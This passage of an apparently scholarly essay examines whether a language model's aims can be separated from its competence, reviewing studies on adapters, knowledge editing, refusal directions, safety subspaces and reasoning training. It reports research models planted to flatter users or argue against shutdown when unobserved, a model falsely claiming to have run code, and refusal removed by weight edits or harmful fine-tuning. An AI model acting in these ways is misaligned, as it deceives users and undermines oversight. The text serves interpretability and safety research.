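A small change can also fail to bring out an ability that the model clearly has. Morris and colleagues found that with the 13-number adapter, the model scored 91% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning but only 83% after supervised fine-tuning. Enlarging the adapter to 120 numbers raised those scores to 95% and 84%. To match reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning needed adapters 100 to 1,000 times as large.

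Their explanation is that a worked solution contains much besides the method, such as wording and layout. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce all of it, and a tiny adapter is too small to hold that much. Four right-or-wrong verdicts carry at most four bits, but all of them bear on getting the answer right. The model and the test were the same in both cases, so whether the ability was already there can't explain the difference in the adapter size needed. If supervised training with a tiny adapter fails, the cause may be the training method rather than a missing ability.

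Training on one problem fails in a way that is more revealing about the model. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the one-problem experiment with a Qwen and a Llama model, on mathematics and on logic puzzles. SynLogic consists of computer-generated puzzles of 35 types. Operation and Logic are two parts of KOR-Bench, a set of puzzles meant to depend little on background knowledge. For each subject, the researchers chose the training problem with the selection method from the original experiment:

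| Model and test | Untrained | One problem | Full training set | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 69.2% | 82.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Logic | 8.0% | 8.0% | 46.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% | None |
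| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8% | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0% |

Training on one problem helped on tests where the model could already solve many of the questions within several attempts, and did little or nothing on others. Reinforcement learning on the full set still worked on the harder puzzles. It raised Qwen's score on SynLogic from 1.5% to 42.6%, while training on a single puzzle had produced no gain there.

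The training failed partly because neither model ever solved the selected puzzle at the start, so there was no correct attempt to reinforce. Wu and colleagues then tried easier puzzles, which the models solved in one to five of 16 attempts. Both models soon mastered these and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on different types. In mathematics, by contrast, Wang and colleagues had found that training on a geometry problem improved algebra even more than geometry.

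Qwen may also have succeeded on MATH500 because it had seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 21% of cases. But it never did this with the Operation puzzles, so memorised questions can't explain why one problem also recovered three-quarters of the gap there.

The table supports the symmetry objection but also limits it. Small changes don't improve every ability in every model, so they can bring out reasoning only when it is already within the model's reach. A defender of goal separability might hope that aims, unlike abilities, can all be installed with a small change. One could test this by checking whether installing an aim takes a larger change when the model has no leaning towards it.

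### Habits that a model already has

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, came close to running this test. They wanted to detect bad habits that a model shows only in unusual circumstances. Their method is to fine-tune the model on open examples of a habit while allowing only a random fraction of the trainable parameters to change. They then calculate

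R = score after training the fraction / score after training all of them,

where the score, given by a judging model, is how strongly the fine-tuned model shows the habit. If R is high for a small fraction, the habit was cheap to bring out.

The researchers began with models whose habits they had created. Five versions of Qwen3-8B each misbehaved in one way, such as flattering users or arguing against being shut down, but only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. Each version had a control that always behaved well. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to distinguish the five from their controls. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters succeeded, because every model with a hidden habit then showed it more strongly than its control. Other researchers had built seven models with hidden habits from one original model. The method also distinguished these seven from the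 original, even though the training examples only resembled the hidden habits.

Kane and colleagues then tested habits that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When the researchers trained 5% of an adapter's parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. When they trained all the adapter's parameters, the model learned all three.

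In a similar test, Gemma3-27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, learned to do so openly with 5% of the adapter. It needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence. These thresholds are rough, since another comparison in the paper puts the figure for distress at 15% to 25%. Gemma can already write Greek and talk about birds, so a missing ability can't explain why those habits needed more of the adapter. The difference suggests that the share a disposition needs also depends on what the model is inclined to do.

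This shows more than the size of a change alone can, because Kane and colleagues compared several behaviours in one model, or one behaviour in several models, under the same training. It also fits the objector's account of small changes, since the dispositions that took little training to bring out were ones the models already had. With too small a fraction the models learned nothing, and with too large a fraction the difference disappeared, so a single measurement without controls would have shown little.

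The behaviours that took larger changes to produce are harder to interpret. Human writing contains plenty of anger and bad advice about drugs, so Qwen's pre-training data very probably included both. Its developer may also have trained it not to lash out, which would increase the change needed in the same way that Glarou and Jaggi increased the change needed for medical knowledge. The method has no established error rate, and the researchers tried only a few behaviours in each model.

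### Does a durable, general aim cost more?

The dispositions in these experiments are habits, and the tests score them on questions much like the training examples. Work on alignment training suggests what it takes for good behaviour to carry over to different situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Anthropic's model Claude to behave better in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people about their own dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although these situations were quite different from those in the test. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

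In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. The one-puzzle experiments had a similar result for abilities, since performance improved on one type of puzzle but not on the others. In both cases a narrow change is easy to make, but it is harder to get it to spread unless the model already connects the training examples with the wider set of situations or puzzles.

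So a general disposition probably does take more to instill than a narrow one, as the definition of task complexity would lead us to expect. But Kutasov and colleagues' results concern the kind of training data, and they don't measure how many bits or parameters are needed. They also don't show that training taught Claude a new aim. A model that has read a lot of moral argument may already contain most of what it needs to behave well, and training on advice to other people may be a good way to bring it out.

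Filtering worked very well as a test for biology, but it seems to work less well for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues found that models other researchers had trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can catch, while a disposition such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from many sources. Some earlier studies had found that removing harmful text made it harder to train a model to respond to such text properly. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine. Models that had seen less about the subject learned to refuse medical questions more reliably, so a model evidently doesn't need detailed knowledge of a subject to learn to refuse questions about it.

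None of these experiments measures how large a change is needed to give a model an aim that was absent from pre-training. The behaviours that needed large changes in Kane and colleagues' work come nearest, but it is doubtful that they were absent. An experimenter could invent an aim that hardly any human text expresses, such as making the number of items in every list prime. A one-line prompt would get a capable model to do this, because it already knows what primes are and how to follow instructions. To measure the change needed to instil the aim itself, the experimenter would have to train it in without the prompt, and then check whether the model still pursued it in unfamiliar tasks and when a user asked for a list of exactly ten items.

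## Does the place of an effective change show where something is stored?

Changing a component can affect a behavior that isn't stored there. Cutting the wires in a wall switch puts out a ceiling lamp, but the light doesn't come from the switch, and a second switch across the room may control the lamp just as well. Similarly, if altering part of a language model makes it stop refusing, that part controls refusal, at least in the conditions tested. To say that the model stores its aims in one part and its competence in another is a stronger claim. Wei and colleagues made a model comply by removing under 3% of its weights, which shows that refusal depends on those weights but not that it is stored in them.

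Even with this distinction, one could expect control and storage to be in the same place in practice. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for factual knowledge.

### Finding a fact and editing it

A language model passes its activations through a stack of layers. Besides attention heads, each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the activations at each position separately. Causal tracing is a method for finding the layers that carry a fact. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", to which it gives a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" cuts the probability to 0.001. The experimenter then copies activations from the clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and calculates

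tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p clean − p noisy),

where p is the probability of the right answer. An effect of 1 means that the copied activations brought the answer back completely.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the layers with the largest tracing effects are also the best ones to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, and used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a chosen false answer instead. ROME makes a rank-one change to a single MLP matrix. If editing worked best where the model stored the fact, edits should have succeeded more often for facts with large tracing effects at the edited layer. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers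 it was close to zero.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. These figures may understate how useful tracing is, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, measures of success and datasets, and with a second model. They also tried variants of the task, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

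ROME's high scores mean that an edit at almost any layer could override a fact, even at layers where tracing had found little sign of it. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to. On their account, tracing finds where information travels as the model answers, while editing finds where an intervention can change the answer.

Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing and editing success rose and fell together across layers, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing worked over a much wider range of layers. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that tracing did point to better places to edit.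 These results compare layers, while the correlation of −0.13 compares facts at one layer, so they don't directly contradict it. Tracing results can also change with wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20 for different phrasings of the sentence.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, confirmed that tracing a fact through its effect on the output is a poor guide to editing, but found that it helps to locate where the model retrieves the fact, before it turns the fact into an answer. For athletes and their sports, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the MLPs where their accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs so that the model named the wrong sport for athletes.

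Across three models, these edits held up better when the question was changed to multiple-choice. The models were also slower to recover the original answers after retraining on half of the edited facts. Edits to the components that causal tracing identified often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

Whether an edit works across different ways of asking is better evidence about storage than whether it works on the original question. If several switches control one bulb, rewiring one switch leaves the others working, but removing the bulb makes them all useless. Similarly, if an edit changes the stored fact itself, the change should appear however someone asks. Removing the refusal direction passes part of this test, since it works in 14 languages. But a blown fuse also disables every switch, so a change that works everywhere could still be a change to a control.

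### Truthfulness at random places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the same inference on the disposition to tell the truth when a popular misconception is available. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. In an earlier method, researchers had trained a classifier on each head's activations to distinguish true answers from false ones. They then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers and added a fixed direction to the output of each, which made the model more truthful.

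When Wang and Veitch repeated this, the selected heads did much better than random sets of 16, which often had no noticeable effect. This difference may not show that truthfulness is located in the selected heads, because the fixed directions came from the same activations as the classifiers and might have been poor directions for the other heads. So they trained an edit for each set of heads to find the best result that set allowed. With trained edits, the selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but the random sets often did just as well.

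They then trained edits at 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Edits at five of the heads matched the full fine-tuning, though none of those five had an especially accurate classifier. Edits at the other 19 did less well, so the place still matters somewhat. The originally selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities a model assigns to given answers instead of what it writes.

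Haseeb and Tahir found that restoring five selected heads reduced misaligned answers much more than restoring five random ones. But they did not train edits for the random heads, so their experiment doesn't rule out that those heads could control the same behaviour.

### Where preference training and reasoning training land

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the researchers compared published models before and after training of two broad kinds. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, or answers marked as good over those marked as bad, and developers often use it to shape a model's manner and values. Reasoning training rewards correct solutions. The methods called DPO and KTO in this table are preference training, and the models trained with GRPO and PRIME learned mathematics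 or other reasoning:

| Model and method | Parameters changed | Average rank of the change, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B, DPO | 18.6% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3 8B, KTO | 18.8% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GRPO | 31.5% | 99.4% |
| Eurus 7B, PRIME | 23.0% | 99.5% |

Across all the models in the study, training changed about 5% to 30% of the parameters. In the two models examined layer by layer, one from each kind of training, it changed a similar share of nearly every weight matrix. The main exceptions were the small components that rescale activations between steps.

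The rank of a change is the number of independent patterns it contains. A rank-one adapter can change every entry of a matrix, while a change to only the diagonal of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix alters one entry in 4,096 and can still have the full rank of 4,096. Like the diagonal change, the changes in the table alter few entries but have almost the highest rank the matrices allow.

The shape of a weight change depends partly on the training method. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA adapters add strong new components to weight matrices, while full fine-tuning does not. A change's low rank may therefore be a property of the adapter, and is weak evidence about the disposition or skill that the change brings out.

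Preference training and reasoning training also change many of the same parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model with DPO and compared it with a PRIME model that had the same starting point but different training data. PRIME changed 59.1% of the parameters that DPO changed, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. If aims and competence were stored in separate places, and each kind of training mainly changed one of them, we would expect less overlap. However, the contrast between the two kinds of training is not clean, because people also prefer correct answers.

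The number of parameters that change seems to depend more on how familiar the training text is to the model. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers left about 90% of its parameters unchanged, while preference training on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged.

These percentages also depend on rounding. The models store each weight in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight of about 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, and rounding erases much smaller changes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a measure suited to this format and found that reasoning training left 36% to 92% of parameters unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, which makes each training step larger, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient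 Distributed RL* (2026) cites a similar finding by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), who eliminated the sparsity by training at higher numerical precision. A count of changed parameters therefore misses many small changes.

Rounding is only part of the explanation, because the visible changes repeatedly occur in similar places. Zhu and colleagues compared five versions of one model, trained on different data and with different algorithms. In a middle layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that had changed in either of two versions had changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. The researchers attribute this to the structure of the pre-trained model. When they rotated weight matrices without changing the model's behaviour, the extra overlap disappeared. Which individual weights change therefore depends on how the model's numbers are arranged, even when the model computes the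 same thing.

### When many places work

Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated the training but updated only the parameters that had changed the first time. The resulting models matched or beat the originals and had nearly identical weights. Training other parts of the model might have worked too, so this result doesn't establish that the new behaviour is stored in those parameters.

In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics and on sorting names alphabetically. They let only a random 1% of the parameters change in each run. Nearly all of the 20 random subsets matched or beat full training, although any two shared almost no parameters. Results collapsed when the share fell to about 0.01% or less. Morris and colleagues also used fixed random matrices to spread the changes from their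 13-number adapter, so they hadn't selected a place for reasoning either.

The choice of parameters can still make a difference, although a random choice can work fairly well. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) studied training in which a model writes its own answers and a stronger model gives feedback on each token. Full training reached 35.52% accuracy on a reasoning test. Training only the parameters that full training had changed reached 35.10%, while training a random subset of the same size reached 32.92%.

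The same is true of whole layers. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train a single steering vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, leaving everything else frozen. They repeated this at each of the model's 28 layers. These are some of the averages over six mathematics tests, with the layers numbered from 0:

| Where the vector was added | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
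|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 14.3% | 0% |
| Layer 0 | 35.1% | 71% |
| Layer 16 | 40.1% | 87% |
| Layer 23 | 20.9% | 22% |
| Layer 27 (the last) | 29.4% | 51% |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9% | 97% |
| No vector, all weights trained | 43.8% | 100% |

Part of this gap closes if the untrained model simply always chooses its most likely token instead of sampling from its probabilities, which raises its score to 24.8%. But most single-layer changes raised the score much further, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern with smaller gains.

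Changes at layer 0, layer 16 and most other layers can each be effective in bringing out a model's reasoning. If each result showed where reasoning is stored, then reasoning would be spread through most of the network and would have no separate location. If the results don't show this, a change can succeed at one layer while reasoning is stored somewhere else, so success at layer 16 alone is not evidence that reasoning is stored there. The same argument applies to a vector or adapter that makes a model misbehave.

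The vectors also worked in different ways. The last layer's vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To", and adding "To" to the prompt gave about three-quarters of that vector's improvement. The second-to-last layer's vector worked mostly through the last layer's MLP. As changes from earlier layers passed through the network, they became almost perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. Yet by the end of the network, the average effects of all the vectors except the last layer's were similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The two misalignment directions with a similarity of only 0.04 also converged later in the network, though less closely.

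A failed change is no better a guide to where something is stored. Vectors added at layers 23 and 24 did badly, but Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the rescaling of activations at the start of layer 25. The poor results therefore don't show that layers 23 and 24 play no part in reasoning.

### Looking for a part specific to safety

The location claim could still hold if the changes that affect safety shared some part of the weights that other changes did not affect. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models. A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions, as a flat floor contains every combination of north and east.

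They began with the alignment update, which is the difference between the weights of a developer's chat model and those of its base model. For each weight matrix, they ranked the directions in this update by how much of the change each accounted for. If the leading directions are the columns of a matrix U, then P = UUᵀ is a projection, which splits any later update T into two parts:

T = PT + (I − P)T,

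where I is the identity matrix, which leaves T as it is. PT lies within the leading directions and (I − P)T lies outside them. If the only leading direction is east, an update of three steps east and four north splits into the three steps east and the four north.

The researchers fine-tuned each chat model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 examples of harmful answers. They kept only the part of each update that lay within the leading directions. If these directions were specific to safety, keeping only that part should have preserved the effect of the harmful training much better than that of the mathematics training. As a control, they kept the same number of directions chosen at random from the alignment update. The table compares the leading half of the directions with a random half. A judging model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

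| Model | GSM8K, leading half | GSM8K, random half | Harmfulness, leading half | Harmfulness, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 25% | 23% | 3.51 | 3.37 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 55% | 53% | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65% | 64% | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 74% | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Llama-2 7B | 26% | 25% | 2.61 | 2.09 |

The leading directions made both kinds of training more effective in all five models. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour changes easily along these directions, for better or worse. But the effect on mathematics is only one or two points, which could be chance in any one model. In Llama-2 7B, the leading half preserved 52% of the harmful training's effect, compared with 21% for a random half. For mathematics, the figures were about 60% and 50%. The leading directions in that model may therefore matter more for harmful behaviour than for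 mathematics, but they clearly affect both.

The researchers then trained the models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, and removed the part of the update that lay within the leading directions. This reduced both harmfulness and the gains in mathematics, whereas a safety filter should have kept the gains. Removing the leading directions lowered mathematics performance more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness by about the same amount. Filtering one layer at a time in Qwen2.5 1.5B also failed to reduce harmfulness separately from the gains in mathematics.

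Next, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates to check whether a safety subspace lay elsewhere. The updates from harmful training overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with the alignment update. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced activations with many of the same main directions, so the researchers found no distinct safety region in the models' activations either.

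The comparison of activations is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose the activations are at +1 along some line for every harmful prompt and at −1 for every harmless one. The measure would report complete overlap because both groups lie along the same direction, even though a threshold at zero would separate them perfectly. This could reconcile the result with Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations cluster by whether a request is harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues say their results are compatible with steering. They accept that one direction can strongly control refusal in a given model, but doubt that it belongs to a stable subspace reserved for safety.

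A defender of the location claim can also reply that Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces, a limit they acknowledge. In many stairwells with a switch at each end, the lamp is on only when the two switches are in different positions, so you need to know both positions to tell whether it is on. A model might likewise encode a disposition in a combination of activations that no fixed set of directions isolates, or spread it over weights that also serve other purposes. This reply keeps the location claim possible, but it doesn't support the claim until someone describes such an arrangement and shows that it predicts which changes will affect aims but not competence. If aims are spread over the same weights as competence, they may still be distinct in some sense, but they don't occupy a separate part of the model.

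### Separable without a separate place

The evidence so far gives little support to the location claim. For facts, truthfulness and reasoning, researchers have found effective changes in places where they had no reason to think these were stored, and the most direct search for a part specific to safety did not find one. This does not prove that goals and competence share a location, because changes in many places can affect something stored elsewhere.

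Goals could be separable from competence wherever they are stored, since even a change to every weight could alter an aim and spare competence. Ponkshe and colleagues describe safety as entangled with general learning, but their results don't rule out this kind of separability. They kept different amounts of the update in two Qwen models trained on the mixture of mathematics and harmful answers. Harmfulness varied, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at about 61% to 62% in one model and 64% to 65% in the other.

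The improvement in mathematics from the same training fell along with harmfulness. The filter failed to separate these two effects of one update, but that doesn't show that every update would produce both. Training on the mathematics problems alone raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's GSM8K score from 47% to 61%. Training on the mixture raised it to 60% and also made the model more harmful, so the two trained models had similar scores but differed in how readily they gave harmful answers.

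## Which experiments could show that aims and competence are separate?

When a tiny change makes a model stop refusing harmful requests, the side effects of the change are better evidence about whether aims and competence are separate than its size is. If the model still reasons as well as before, and a different change improves its reasoning without affecting what it refuses, then refusal and reasoning can vary independently. Neuropsychologists have used this kind of comparison for decades to work out which human abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

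### What brain injuries can show

A dissociation is a case in which an injury impairs one ability and spares another. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) gives a 1955 example from the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. Teuber pointed out that even if patients with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, that doesn't show that this part of the brain is specifically for vision, because sight may just be more vulnerable than touch to damage there.

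Experiments on rats show that a single dissociation can be misleading. Karl Lashley reported in 1930 that rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, no matter which part they lost. They could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. The complex maze may need more of the same tissue, so the result doesn't show that rats use separate regions for the two mazes. In a language model, refusal could likewise be more fragile than arithmetic, so that slight damage of any kind removes refusal first.

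Teuber therefore looked for a double dissociation, which would require a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who has trouble with touch but not sight. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example from speech, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice explained the advantage of such pairs in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988). If two abilities share one system and one needs more of its resources, damage can remove the more demanding ability and spare the other, but the reverse should not happen.

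Davies argues that a double dissociation supports separate components only as the best available explanation, which a better one may replace, so Teuber went too far in calling it conclusive proof. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (reissued 2022), found apparent double dissociations in a neural network with only one mechanism. They attribute these to ordinary variation, since damaging a network many times will occasionally hurt one task far more than the other. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes the results of systematically damaging a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations usually won't reveal a system's real parts.

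The electrical example mainly weakens the location claim, but chance can also mislead tests of whether goals are separable. If an experimenter tries hundreds of small changes to a model and reports the two most selective ones, their apparent selectivity may be due to chance alone.

### Four possible results

Imagine a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and solves 40% of a set of hard mathematics problems. An experimenter makes one change aimed at refusal and, starting again from the original model, another aimed at reasoning. The numbers in this table are invented:

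| Result | After the refusal change | After the reasoning change |
|---|---|---|
| Both changes are selective | Refuses 50%, solves 40% | Refuses 90%, solves 60% |
| Both changes have side effects | Refuses 50%, solves 25% | Refuses 60%, solves 60% |
| Only the refusal change is selective | Refuses 50%, solves 40% | Refuses 20%, solves 60% |
| The reasoning change hardly works | Refuses 50%, solves 40% | Refuses 90%, solves 41% |

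If both changes are selective, they form a double dissociation, which supports separation. If both have side effects, the result counts against separation, but not decisively, because goal separability requires only that some change be selective, and a more precise one might be. Repeated failure by people trying hard to avoid side effects would be much stronger evidence against it.

When only the refusal change is selective, the result is ambiguous, because a single quantity, such as the model's eagerness to answer, could explain it. A slight increase in eagerness might reduce refusals without improving mathematics, while a larger increase might reduce refusals further and also make the model persist with hard problems. The refusal change technically satisfies goal separability, but perhaps only because refusals are easier to shift. If the reasoning change hardly works, its lack of side effects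 is not evidence that aims and competence are separate.

Even the double dissociation could come from a single underlying quantity, such as carefulness. A less careful model might refuse less often but do no worse at mathematics, if the original amount of care wasn't helping with such hard problems. A more careful model might do better at mathematics but refuse no more often, if it already refused nearly everything it should.

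In 1988, John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter test, which Kadlec and van Rooij describe and examine in *Beyond Existence*. If a single quantity controls both scores, and each score only rises or only falls as that quantity grows, then the two scores must either always move together or always move in opposite directions. A reversed association is a set of results in which the scores sometimes move together and sometimes move in opposite directions, which rules out any single quantity of this kind.

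To find one here, the experimenter could look for a way to get both effects in the same model:

| | Solves 40% | Solves 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses 90%** | Original model | Reasoning change |
| **Refuses 50%** | Refusal change | Both changes |

The model with both changes refuses less and does better at mathematics than the original. The model with only the reasoning change refuses more and does better at mathematics than the one with only the refusal change. Neither carefulness nor eagerness alone can explain the results for all four models.

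A quantity that helps up to a point and then hurts could still produce a reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij give the example of a score equal to x − x², which rises until x reaches 0.5 and then falls. They use it to show that a reversed association doesn't prove that two processes are independent, because one may drive the other. If longer reasoning first improved a model's answers and then made them worse, an experimenter would have to measure the length of its reasoning as well.

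### Changing refusal in models that reason

In ordinary chat models, Arditi and colleagues removed a refusal direction with little loss in standard test scores, and Wei and colleagues kept much of a model's accuracy by carefully choosing which weights to remove. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports a less clean result for four models that write out their reasoning before answering. Three of them learned to reason by training on a larger model's answers, and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning.

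Removing a refusal direction made all four models more compliant, but less reliably than in chat models. The researchers tested 24 requests that every model normally refused and scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. When the direction was taken from the models' reasoning, average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.89.

The researchers used competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a collection of hard reasoning puzzles to measure how much reasoning declined. Ten of the 12 scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% in relative terms. A drop of that size would take a model from 60% to between 57% and 42%.

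This looks like a refusal change with side effects, but the contrast with chat models could come from the tests as well as the models. These tests were harder, and the easier ones given to the chat models may have missed similar damage. The mathematics test, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, so a model that solves 20 of them drops 5% if it misses one more.

Damage to a model can also be mistaken for remaining refusal. With a direction taken from the end of the prompt instead, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 40% of its answers, compared with 2% before. The researchers scored unfinished answers as 0, which lowered the model's average compliance to 0.56, even though nearly all the answers it finished complied.

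Refusal and reasoning may be hard to separate in these models partly because the models often decide whether to refuse while they reason. For one harmful request, the researchers supplied the opening sentence of a model's reasoning and let it continue 15 times. The model refused every time when the opening said "someone is asking me" for the information, but an opening in which it was "trying to figure out" the same thing led to almost full compliance. A change that interferes with this process may well interfere with reasoning about other subjects.

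### What reasoning training does to safety

The opposite experiment is to improve a model's reasoning and see whether it responds differently to harmful requests. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) did this with several Qwen2.5 models in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, comparing RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Across five sets of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell on average by 3 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 25 points after supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that RLVR can improve reasoning without making the model less safe.

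Results for the individual models are less tidy. The table shows harmful answers on the largest set, which has 1,000 requests, alongside scores on two mathematics tests:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | 26.1% → 28.2% | 64.6% → 78.2% | 0.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR | 62.6% → 52.6% | 63.6% → 80.2% | 8.6% → 24.0% |
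| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR | 14.3% → 17.1% | 77.2% → 76.2% | 10.0% → 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR | 9.9% → 15.7% | 81.6% → 82.2% | 13.3% → 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% → 27.5% | 81.6% → 93.2% | 13.3% → 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% → 50.3% | 81.6% → 91.6% | 13.3% → 53.3% |

The average for RLVR depends heavily on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to most requests before training and so had little safety to lose. Its rate of harmful answers fell by 10 points in the version shown here, and by 25 points in another that Cho and colleagues trained with a different algorithm. The other four RLVR models all gave harmful answers slightly more often on this set after training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the increase of 5.8 points is larger than chance would explain.

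The comparison between training methods isn't well matched either. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter model solved one more after RLVR and 12 or 14 more after supervised fine-tuning. Much of the difference in safety could therefore come from how far each kind of training changed the model. The most useful result is for Qwen2.5-7B, which improved a great deal at mathematics and hardly changed in harmfulness. But that model had only been pre-trained, so the result doesn't show that RLVR would preserve a disposition to refuse that a developer had added later.

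Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why RLVR might leave safety alone. They treat an answer as following one of many possible paths. In the ideal outcome of training, the new probability of each path is proportional to

old probability × exp(g/β),

where g is the path's chance of success and β sets the penalty for departing from the original model. If a path's chance of being safe is statistically independent of its chance of success, this reweighting leaves the overall safety rate unchanged.

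That assumption nearly presupposes the conclusion. The theory also treats each prompt separately, so if harmful requests earn no reward, the model's answers to them ideally stay the same. But real training on mathematics adjusts weights that the model also uses to answer harmful requests.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found much larger side effects when they compared reasoning models from several families with the models their developers had started from. The starting models complied with under 5% of 313 harmful requests. The reasoning models, which had been trained on harmless subjects such as mathematics and programming, had compliance rates ranging from 60% to 95%. Yong and Bach say some of these models learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation.

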